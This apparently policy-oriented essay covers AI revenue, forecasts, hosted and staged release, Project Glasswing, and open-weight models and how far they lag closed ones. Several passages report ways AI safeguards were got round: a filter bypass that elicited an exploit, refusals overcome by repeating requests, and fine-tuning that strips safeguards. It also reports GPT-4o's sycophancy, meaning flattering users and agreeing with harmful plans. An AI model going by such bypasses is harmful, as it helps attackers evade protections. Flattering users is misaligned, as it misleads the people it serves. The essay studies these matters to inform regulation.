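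The price of using AI models is clearly falling, but estimates of how fast vary widely with the test and the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the price of a given level of performance fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year. In another, the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. Low prices do not always reflect low costs, since companies such as OpenAI still sell at a loss with investors' money. These figures also cover only the use of a model, which costs far less than training one.

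Falling prices give developers a reason to keep releasing better models. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge extra until competitors arrive. At the average rate of decline, a company still selling the same capability after a year would have to sell 13 times as much of it to keep its revenue steady. Cheaper AI attracts more use, but releasing a new capability lets the company charge the higher price again.

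### How well people have forecast the loop

Simple extrapolation has worked well over periods of a few months. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) projected that OpenAI would pass $20 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year. You and Bye put OpenAI and Anthropic together at about $30 billion at that point, including $9 billion for Anthropic, which leaves about $21 billion for OpenAI. In early 2026, Epoch AI wrote that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by the middle of the year if trends continued, and The Decoder reported that it had done so by June.

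The companies' forecasts were too low. They projected a combined $85 billion in revenue for 2027, which The Information once described as optimistic. In the third quarter of 2026 they took in about $27 billion, a rate of $108 billion a year. In late 2025 Anthropic expected its first profit in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025). It made an operating profit of nearly $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but had an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

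Other forecasts were too high. Parekh, in *AI*, quotes a 2026 New York Times headline in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could grow 80-fold that year. By October its annualised revenue had grown ninefold, to $81 billion. Even current revenue can be hard to establish. In September OpenAI gave investors an annualised figure of about $70 billion, but a month later reported about $50 billion.

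Forecasts of AI capability have tended to be too low, even from people who expected rapid progress. In November 2025 OpenAI predicted that AI would make modest discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says your routine work is too mundane for you to notice*. In September 2026 one of its internal models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reported. OpenAI also says it met its target of an "automated research intern" by September 2026, though it set the target and judged the result itself. Governments were further off. CFG quotes Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, as saying that when the EU negotiated its current budget, officials thought AI would approach human reasoning only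 around 2050, whereas she now expected it the following year.

These forecasts give a regulator some guidance for the next six months and very little for the next four years.

### Rapid acceleration or slow adoption

People who expect rapid acceleration think the cycle of sales, investment and research will speed up as AI takes over the research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A developer could run many copies of such a system, so it could add research labour by adding chips. Each new capability could also open a market that older models could not serve, and sales in that market would pay for more chips.

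Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue against this picture in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change their procedures, train staff, satisfy regulators and learn where a system fails. Factories gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines around electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades as well, which is partly why they favour resilience-building policies over drastic limits on development.

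Business data from 2026 suggest that AI adoption has slowed. Of the 85,000 customers whose purchases the payments company Ramp tracks, about 45 percent pay for Anthropic's services, according to Understanding AI, but that share has barely grown since July, and OpenAI's has been flat since mid-2025. According to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two strongest, on real tasks from its own work in November. None met the standard it expects of an employee, and an organisation that has to check every result cannot hand over a whole job to AI.

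The same data give reason to doubt that slow adoption will soon leave research short of money. A small number of heavy users can pay for a great deal of research while most institutions change little. Customers who were already paying Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025 spent about ten times as much a year later, and the number of customers that brought in at least $100,000 over 12 months rose from about 950 to more than 11,900. At OpenAI's business customers, 17 percent of users worked with Codex, the company's coding agent, but Codex accounted for 63 percent of all the text the models processed.

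AI developers are among the heaviest users of AI, and they face few of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. They do not have to wait for a hospital to approve a new procedure or a bank to retrain its staff. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore better evidence that AI will take time to change most workplaces than that the next model will take time to arrive.

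It may still limit the loop later on. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from over 140 percent in the second quarter to about 47 percent in the third. Growth of 47 percent a quarter would still multiply revenue 4.7 times in a year, but growth in the latest months looks slower. Annualised revenue rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion in October. If that rise took three months, the pace is about 2.4-fold a year, which lies between the two assumptions in the worked example. Some of the slowdown may reflect customers who moved to OpenAI. But the Hindustan Times article also describes companies that now limit their engineers' spending on AI, and large customers such as Meta and Microsoft that are steering staff towards in-house tools.

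### What a fall in investment would do

Investors gave mixed signals in November 2026. Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in its stock market debut and related private sales, the largest such sum on record, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Yet the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11 percent since early October, and OpenAI's latest funding round had raised $11 billion of the $30 billion the company had hoped for. Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more on capital investment than their operations produce in cash, so they too need outside money.

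If that money stopped coming in, developers that run at a loss would have to cut back first. At its third-quarter revenue, OpenAI would need to cut its costs by about half to break even. Anthropic is closer to covering its running costs, but it has less freedom to reduce them. It could not cancel about 80 percent of its infrastructure commitments when those commitments totaled $518 billion, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026). Amodei has acknowledged that the company could overextend itself by buying too much computing power. That risk depends on sales growth, and the growth needed may be fairly low. The research firm Exponential View estimates that sales growth of about 2 percent a month through 2030 would cover Anthropic's costs.

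The losses would spread to suppliers and lenders. If Anthropic defaulted on its chip lease, Broadcom could owe up to a reported $29 billion, and lenders it doesn't protect would depend on the resale value of the chips. Google has made similar guarantees for the rent on several data centres. Companies that had counted on large orders from AI developers would then have less to invest.

Research would slow more gradually than spending. Companies would keep running the chips and data centres they had already bought, and builders would probably finish some of the data centres under construction. A developer short of cash could move chips from research to serving paying customers, which would protect its income but leave fewer chips for developing its next model. You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because many organisations have not yet adopted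 existing models.

A slump would also make some research easier. Bankrupt or shrinking companies would sell or rent out chips cheaply, so universities and smaller developers could run experiments they can't afford now. Published methods and weights would remain available. There might be fewer companies at the frontier but more that could match the previous year's models.

Financial pressure could also change how developers bring models to market. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called them a last resort. A developer that could no longer raise capital would have a stronger reason to sell a model it might otherwise have kept for its own research, or to shorten testing before release. Regulators could then face slower research progress and more hurried releases at the same time.

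## Renting access: hosted services and staged release

Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their money from hosted access, which lets a company charge for each use. It also lets the company watch for misuse, change the model after release and switch it off.

### How a hosted model works

When someone types a question into an app, or a program sends one through an API, the text goes to a data centre. The host's software checks which account sent it and whether that account has used up its allowance. Separate AI systems called classifiers may then check the text for signs of misuse. If they find nothing wrong, the model writes an answer and the host sends it back. The weights never leave the data centre, so the host can change any of these steps for all its customers at once.

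Identity checks show who opened an account, but not who is using it or why. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the filters for people who work in computer security, requires official photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Ordinary sign-up checks seem much easier to defeat. Anthropic says rivals used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models.

Rate limits cap how much an account can use in a given time, which slows spam and bulk copying. Logs help the host spot attacks spread over many harmless-looking requests. In June 2026 Anthropic introduced a rule to keep all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, so those customers lose some privacy.

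Filters are hard to get right because attackers and defenders often ask the same questions. A programmer who asks whether some code has a security flaw may want to fix the flaw or exploit it. A filter strict enough to stop attackers would also get in the way of repairs.

### What GPT-2 and GPT-3 were meant to teach

OpenAI's first well-known staged release involved published weights, not a hosted model. The company announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and abusive posts. It built GPT-2 in four sizes and published the smallest, with 124 million parameters, straight away. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November.

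Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain that OpenAI wanted to use findings from the smaller versions to decide what to do with the larger ones. Delaying the larger versions also gave the public time to become more sceptical of what they read, and gave four outside research groups time to study the model. One group examined how extremists might use it, and another how easily its text fooled people. OpenAI monitored online forums and found some talk of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, but no sign of large-scale misuse. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that forums reveal little about what governments and skilled criminals do.

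The delay could not have lasted much longer, because students at two universities had reproduced GPT-2 and one group had published its version. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists before publishing its research, which led to alarmist headlines. OpenAI also could not reverse any stage of the release, because it could not take back weights that people had downloaded. Even a developer that begins with hosted access may lose control early. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer offered it as a hosted service.

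OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 private and in June 2020 began to rent out access to the model through an API. OpenAI (2020) said it did this because sales would help pay for research, most organisations could not afford to run such a large model themselves, and it could respond to misuse more easily. It started with a small group of customers and reviewed each application's risks and intended users before the application went live. It wanted to learn what problems arose in real use while it could still change the terms of access.

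OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of actors with a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had limited the length of answers because it expected propagandists to want long articles, but it found in a pilot study that the limit had little effect on violations. Existing safety benchmarks often did not match the misuse it saw. The people who monitored forums for misuse of GPT-2 could have learned little of this, because they saw only what people chose to discuss in public.

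### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw allowed an attacker to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long and wanted the maintainers of important software to fix their flaws first.

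Anthropic therefore gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million of free use. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most of these partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

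Despite the restriction, a handful of people in a private online chat group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was located from leaked information about the company's past practices. They apparently did not use it for attacks. The security executive David Lindner estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable.

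By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). In Anthropic's own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They found that 90.6 percent were real and 62.4 percent deserved the rating. Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14 percent. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reporting.

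Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. For exploitation, it combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that Mythos Preview improved on earlier models. In its tests, the model carried out attacks on vulnerable networks that would take human professionals days.

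Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing supplied both the new model and a large budget for using it, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software that moves data between computers, had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview then found only one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

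Anthropic could have tested Epoch AI's explanation by giving some partners an older model and an equal budget. The closest comparison comes from Mozilla, which used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. This is still weak evidence, because Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

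Later figures confirmed that repair was the slow step. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public ledger after almost five months. By then Anthropic had counted 26,153 findings, but the ledger listed only 2,736 of them and marked 202 as fixed. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. The ledger also appears to leave out repairs that partners made to their own products. Still, the gap between the ratings is a good reason not to accept the model's counts of serious flaws without checking them.

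### One model in two forms

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with its cybersecurity filters removed. Anthropic also planned to give some biology researchers a version with the cybersecurity filters but without the biology and chemistry ones. Both models cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

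If Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user receives a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions and admitted that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests. If attackers are rare, most diverted sessions will be harmless. Suppose the classifiers divert 4 percent of a million sessions, or 40,000, and 100 of the million come from attackers. Even if the classifiers catch every attacker, 99.75 percent of the diverted sessions are harmless.

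OpenAI at first withheld the most capable version of GPT-2 from the public. Everyone who uses Fable 5 gets the most capable version, and only filters block its dangerous abilities, so the strength of the filters matters far more. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round the filters on almost any request, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. AISI made progress towards one in a short test.

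Soon after the public launch, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write an exploit, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports. Anthropic replied that the method exposed no ability unique to its Mythos models, but still trained a stronger filter. According to The Decoder, the new filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often.

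Since October, Anthropic has offered security professionals three levels of access. Individuals can apply for the lowest, which covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software. The middle level is for organisations that carry out authorised test attacks, with up to 75 users each. The highest level is for testing systems such as power grids. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews applications with the US government.

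### What wide use reveals

Large numbers of users expose rare faults. If a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 10 percent chance of finding it. If 500 million people each have one conversation a week, it will appear about 5,000 times a week.

Users also notice problems that testers were not looking for. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it had become sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong or wanted to do something harmful. OpenAI later said that its tests before release had generally looked good, and that the small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it. In training, the company had given more weight to users' ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

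Some expert testers had felt that the updated GPT-4o was slightly "off", but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. A larger trial that measured only whether people liked the model would probably have missed the problem too, because people enjoy flattery. The public release helped expose it because users could compare answers and complain openly. But by the time OpenAI restored the earlier version, the update had reached a service that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

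A restricted release can reduce this kind of exposure, but it also limits learning from use. The Glasswing partners had an interest in repairing their software and little reason to trick the model into helping criminals, so their experience was a poor guide to how well Fable 5's filters would work with public users.

### Who should decide that a model is safe to rent out

Anthropic and OpenAI hold the records of how people use their models, and outsiders mostly see the figures the companies choose to publish, which can be hard to check. Garrity found that Anthropic's dashboard reported 421 repaired flaws while its ledger listed 202, and that the company had updated the ledger only twice. Independent auditors could examine the records, but a company can end an auditor's access if it dislikes the findings.

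Companies also choose who gets early access. Google and Amazon's cloud division, both Glasswing launch partners, belong to companies that have invested in Anthropic and sell its models. There was good reason to include them because a huge number of people depend on their software, but early access also gave them a head start over smaller competitors. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By then it had admitted about 200 organisations.

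*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" should choose the early users. The board could choose people the developer would overlook, and auditors would not have to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would go further and have regulators run the levels of access. Either body would need technical staff and a way to decide quickly. A government that controlled access could also favour its own allies. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over work like Project Glasswing.

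The conflict of interest is greatest when a company decides that a model is ready for sale. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards for the public release of a model like Mythos Preview. On 2 June it said it had not yet developed them. One week later it released Fable 5 and called its safeguards robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient less than three months earlier.

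A final round of tests could have justified the change within a week, and Anthropic published AISI's partial success against its filters. But outsiders could not see how much the results had improved between 2 and 9 June, or whether the prospect of sales affected the decision. A company can also have a commercial reason to say a model is too dangerous to release, because the claim attracts attention. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Epoch AI's results on exploitation are good evidence that the danger was more than marketing, but they cannot show whether Anthropic released Fable 5 at the right time.

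### Withdrawing a model and undoing reliance on it

A company that hosts a model can withdraw it within hours. On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic cut off all users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with a US government order against access by foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

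Withdrawing a model ends new use of it, but customers still have to deal with the work they built around it. A company whose software sends requests to Fable 5 has to switch to another model, rewrite its instructions and test the results again. Even if the model returns, customers may not get the old arrangement back. After the 19-day suspension, McCann (2026) warned businesses in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* not to expect a simple return to normal, because the safeguards and terms of access had changed.

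Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have depended on it heavily. OpenAI's reversal of the GPT-4o update was easier still, because the company could restore a working earlier version. A model that a hospital has used for two years would be harder to withdraw, because staff may have left or forgotten the old procedure, and the hospital may have cancelled the software that the model replaced. When the Pentagon decided to stop using Claude, it required Anthropic to keep providing the model for up to six months.

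Customers can limit the harm from a model's withdrawal by keeping a second supplier or a manual procedure ready, but this costs money every year and seems wasteful while the model works.

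## Publishing the weights

People who have downloaded a model's weights can use them for as long as they have suitable computers, whatever the developer later decides. Customers who run their own copy therefore do not have to plan for the developer withdrawing the model, but the developer also cannot undo the release if the model turns out to be dangerous.

### What a downloader can do

Weights are large but ordinary computer files. The weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A downloader can run the model on private machines without sending any data to Moonshot, rent it out or pass on copies. A downloader can also fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* notes that this can adapt a general model to a specialised task within hours on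 a single high-end graphics processor. Developers usually keep the training data and code private, so downloaders can alter the finished model but cannot check what it was trained on.

The largest models are far too big for a home computer. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* lists set-ups for Kimi K3 ranging from eight of Nvidia's most powerful chips to 64 or more processors. Most people would have to rent the model from a company that hosts it. That company can keep logs and close accounts, as Anthropic does for Claude, but an attacker can avoid a strict host by trying another or renting the machines directly.

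Moonshot has no such control over copies that other people run. It cannot see their requests, filter them, ban a user or switch the model off. Before publishing a model, developers can still train it to refuse harmful requests, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that people with the weights can often reverse this training easily. Sometimes repeating a request is enough. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few hacking tasks, AISI got past the refusals this way.

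*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes how one skilled person can strip out a model's safeguards and give the altered model to people who could not have done it themselves. Users also sometimes weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data. If the developer finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version, but each downloader decides whether to install it.

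### Why companies give weights away

Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud division, has pointed out that open-weight models are expensive to develop and often have no clear way to earn the money back. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which reports research by the analysis firm RedMonk, lists several ways companies still benefit. Many sell something that people need more of when models are free. Nvidia publishes models and sells the chips that run them. IBM sells consulting and software around its Granite models, while Alibaba and Google use theirs to draw customers to their clouds.

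Free weights also attract users quickly. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many models, Chinese models' share of the text that businesses processed rose from 4.5 percent in early 2025 to 63 percent in the first week of July 2026. This usage brings in much less money than these figures suggest. Closed models accounted for 96 percent of model revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to Linux Foundation figures cited by Tom's Hardware.

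Publishing the weights can make sense for a company that cannot serve all its customers. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Once Moonshot published the weights, other companies could host the model for people it had turned away. Moonshot can still use its licence to get something in return. For an earlier model, Kimi K2, it required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name.

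Governments have their own reasons to support open release. China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030 and sees open-weight models as a way to get there, according to @IT. China supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion.

Some customers also want to run models themselves, for example because they hold confidential records or expect such heavy use that owning the machines is cheaper. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, found that 57 percent of large companies had adopted them and 73 percent had adopted closed ones, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Companies that run a model in-house must handle its security, updates and legal compliance, which helps explain why closed models are more widely adopted.

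These motives can weaken. Meta published its Llama models for years but kept the weights of its newer Muse Spark private. OpenAI did the reverse in 2025, publishing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Alibaba lets anyone use a small version of Qwen 3.8-Max commercially but restricts commercial use of the largest version. A regulator therefore cannot assume that developers will keep their current policies on publishing weights.

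### What others gain

Some safety research is possible only with the weights. Researchers who want to trace how a model reaches an answer need to see its internal calculations, which an API does not show. AISI uses open-weight models for part of its research. Outsiders can also use the weights to check a developer's statements about its model and to repeat an experiment years later on the same version.

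Open-weight models also put downward pressure on prices. AISI compared the cost of tasks that both models in a pair could reliably solve. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a second pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Mozilla attributes much of the 50-fold fall in the price of GPT-4-level performance over three years to open models.

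Independence from a supplier can matter most in an emergency. When attackers targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, it asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It defended itself with one of Z.ai's GLM models instead, according to @IT. Customers of Claude Fable 5 had no way to run that model independently while it was suspended in June.

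Attackers get the same benefit. Mozilla posts security fixes for Firefox publicly before users receive the update, which gives attackers a short time to work out the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that attackers have the advantage because they need only one success, whereas defenders have to protect everything. That is a fair worry for the next few years, but defenders can also run the model on their own code before anyone else sees that code.

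### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Publishing a model adds less danger if similar abilities are already easy to obtain. Researchers therefore measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. They take an open model's score on a set of tests and calculate how much earlier a closed model first reached that score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On 4 November 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. The model scored 337 on the index, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. The lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model. None had appeared by 3 December, so the lag was then 93 days.

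Other models had longer or shorter lags on the day their weights came out: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model. Trends drawn through such uneven data can mislead. Dborin's *Prediction* forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

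Epoch AI averages out the jumps. It compared the best open model with the history of closed ones for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months, up from three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The result depends heavily on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled its test data and counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher outright, the lag rose to six months.

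The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models do this more.

Lags also differ between skills. On 70 short hacking tasks set by AISI, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the lag for hacking at six to seven months in October, and found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual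 reasoning about furniture assembly.

A lag in months is a poor measure of the difference in ability, because closed models sometimes improve in large jumps. AISI saw two such jumps in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July it tested Kimi K3 with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places the model well below the newest closed models at hacking.

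All these methods miss closed models that no outsider has tested, so open models probably lag further behind the best model in existence than these estimates suggest. For a regulator worried about hacking, four to seven months is a better guide than Raschka's 93 days because it comes from tests of hacking ability. The lag could still change quickly. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term path of open models as depending more on economics than on ability, since developers need revenue to keep investing.

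### What the lag is worth to a regulator

If a government restricts a closed model, the public will probably get a similar ability from an open one after roughly the lag between closed and open models. AISI calls this interval "preparation time", because defenders who have the closed model can repair their systems during it.

Suppose a regulator had limited models as capable as Claude Fable 5 to approved users on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released it. The regulator would have expected an open model of the same level around 9 October if the lag was four months, or around 9 December if it was six. According to Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5, and its weights came out on 4 November. The restriction would therefore have kept models of that level from other users for at most 148 days, or nearly five months.

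The regulator would also have needed time to issue the order. If that had taken 60 days, only 88 would have remained. Defenders can also lose much of that time to slow repairs, as Project Glasswing showed.

The calculation assumes that closed developers keep improving their models while they restrict access. If a government stopped their research too, open developers would carry on and the lead would shrink. Anthropic's Dario Amodei accepts this limit in an essay that Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China.

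Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy, asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Measurements have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet many Americans still fear that China is about to win. Qian makes a strong point that if every lead seems too small, a government will keep trying to extend its lead and never use the time it gains for safety.

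### Testing or weakening a model before release

A developer cannot repair published copies of a model, so it has to take most of its precautions before release. In August 2025 OpenAI tested what a malicious downloader might do with gpt-oss by fine-tuning it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then comparing the results with other models.

Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add somewhat to the biological abilities available from open models, and published the weights.

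The method is sound because it measures what other people could turn the model into. Basing the decision on a comparison with models already available is riskier. If ten developers in turn each publish a model two points more dangerous than the last, the danger rises by 20 points in total, even though each developer can truthfully say it added little.

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous before publishing it. The company had noticed the model getting better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it that. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

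Moonshot then compared the model with a version trained without these removals. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of many operating systems. Each version received the program and a short hint, and had to find a way to run its own code on the target. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, and the filtered one on 81.0 percent.

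*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 33 percent. Without filtering, the new model would have scored 57.5 points higher, and filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The published model is therefore still much better at hacking than Kimi K3. People who download it can also try to restore the lost skill by fine-tuning it on security material, which is easy to find.

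The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot says it aims to avoid publishing weights that push hacking ability beyond what already exists. Moonshot said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This rule limits Moonshot, but the limit rises whenever a closed developer releases a stronger model. The comparison is useful, and few developers have published one like it. It suggests that leaving out security data is not enough on its own, at least when a model keeps the rest of its programming skill.

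### Releasing weights in tiers

A developer can release a model in stages. It might begin with hosted access, then give the weights to approved laboratories and security teams, and publish them only if tests and early use reveal no serious danger. Moonshot followed a short version of this process with Kimi K3, offering it as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and publishing the weights on 27 July. The British and American institutes tested the model in between, but eleven days is only enough time for a preliminary test, not for repairing much software.

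Tse and colleagues would apply special precautions only to open models near the frontier in dangerous skills, which exempts the many smaller ones. They would set the danger thresholds lower than for hosted models, because no later safeguard can make up for a mistake. They would also consider who might misuse the model and how well society could cope. Because society's ability to cope can change, weights that are too dangerous to publish in January could be acceptable in June, after defenders had fixed the flaws the model can exploit. Z.ai helped write this guide and also publishes open-weight models, so an outside body would be better placed to judge whether a model meets the thresholds.

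When a developer shares weights only with selected users, it is hard to stop them from spreading further. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum.

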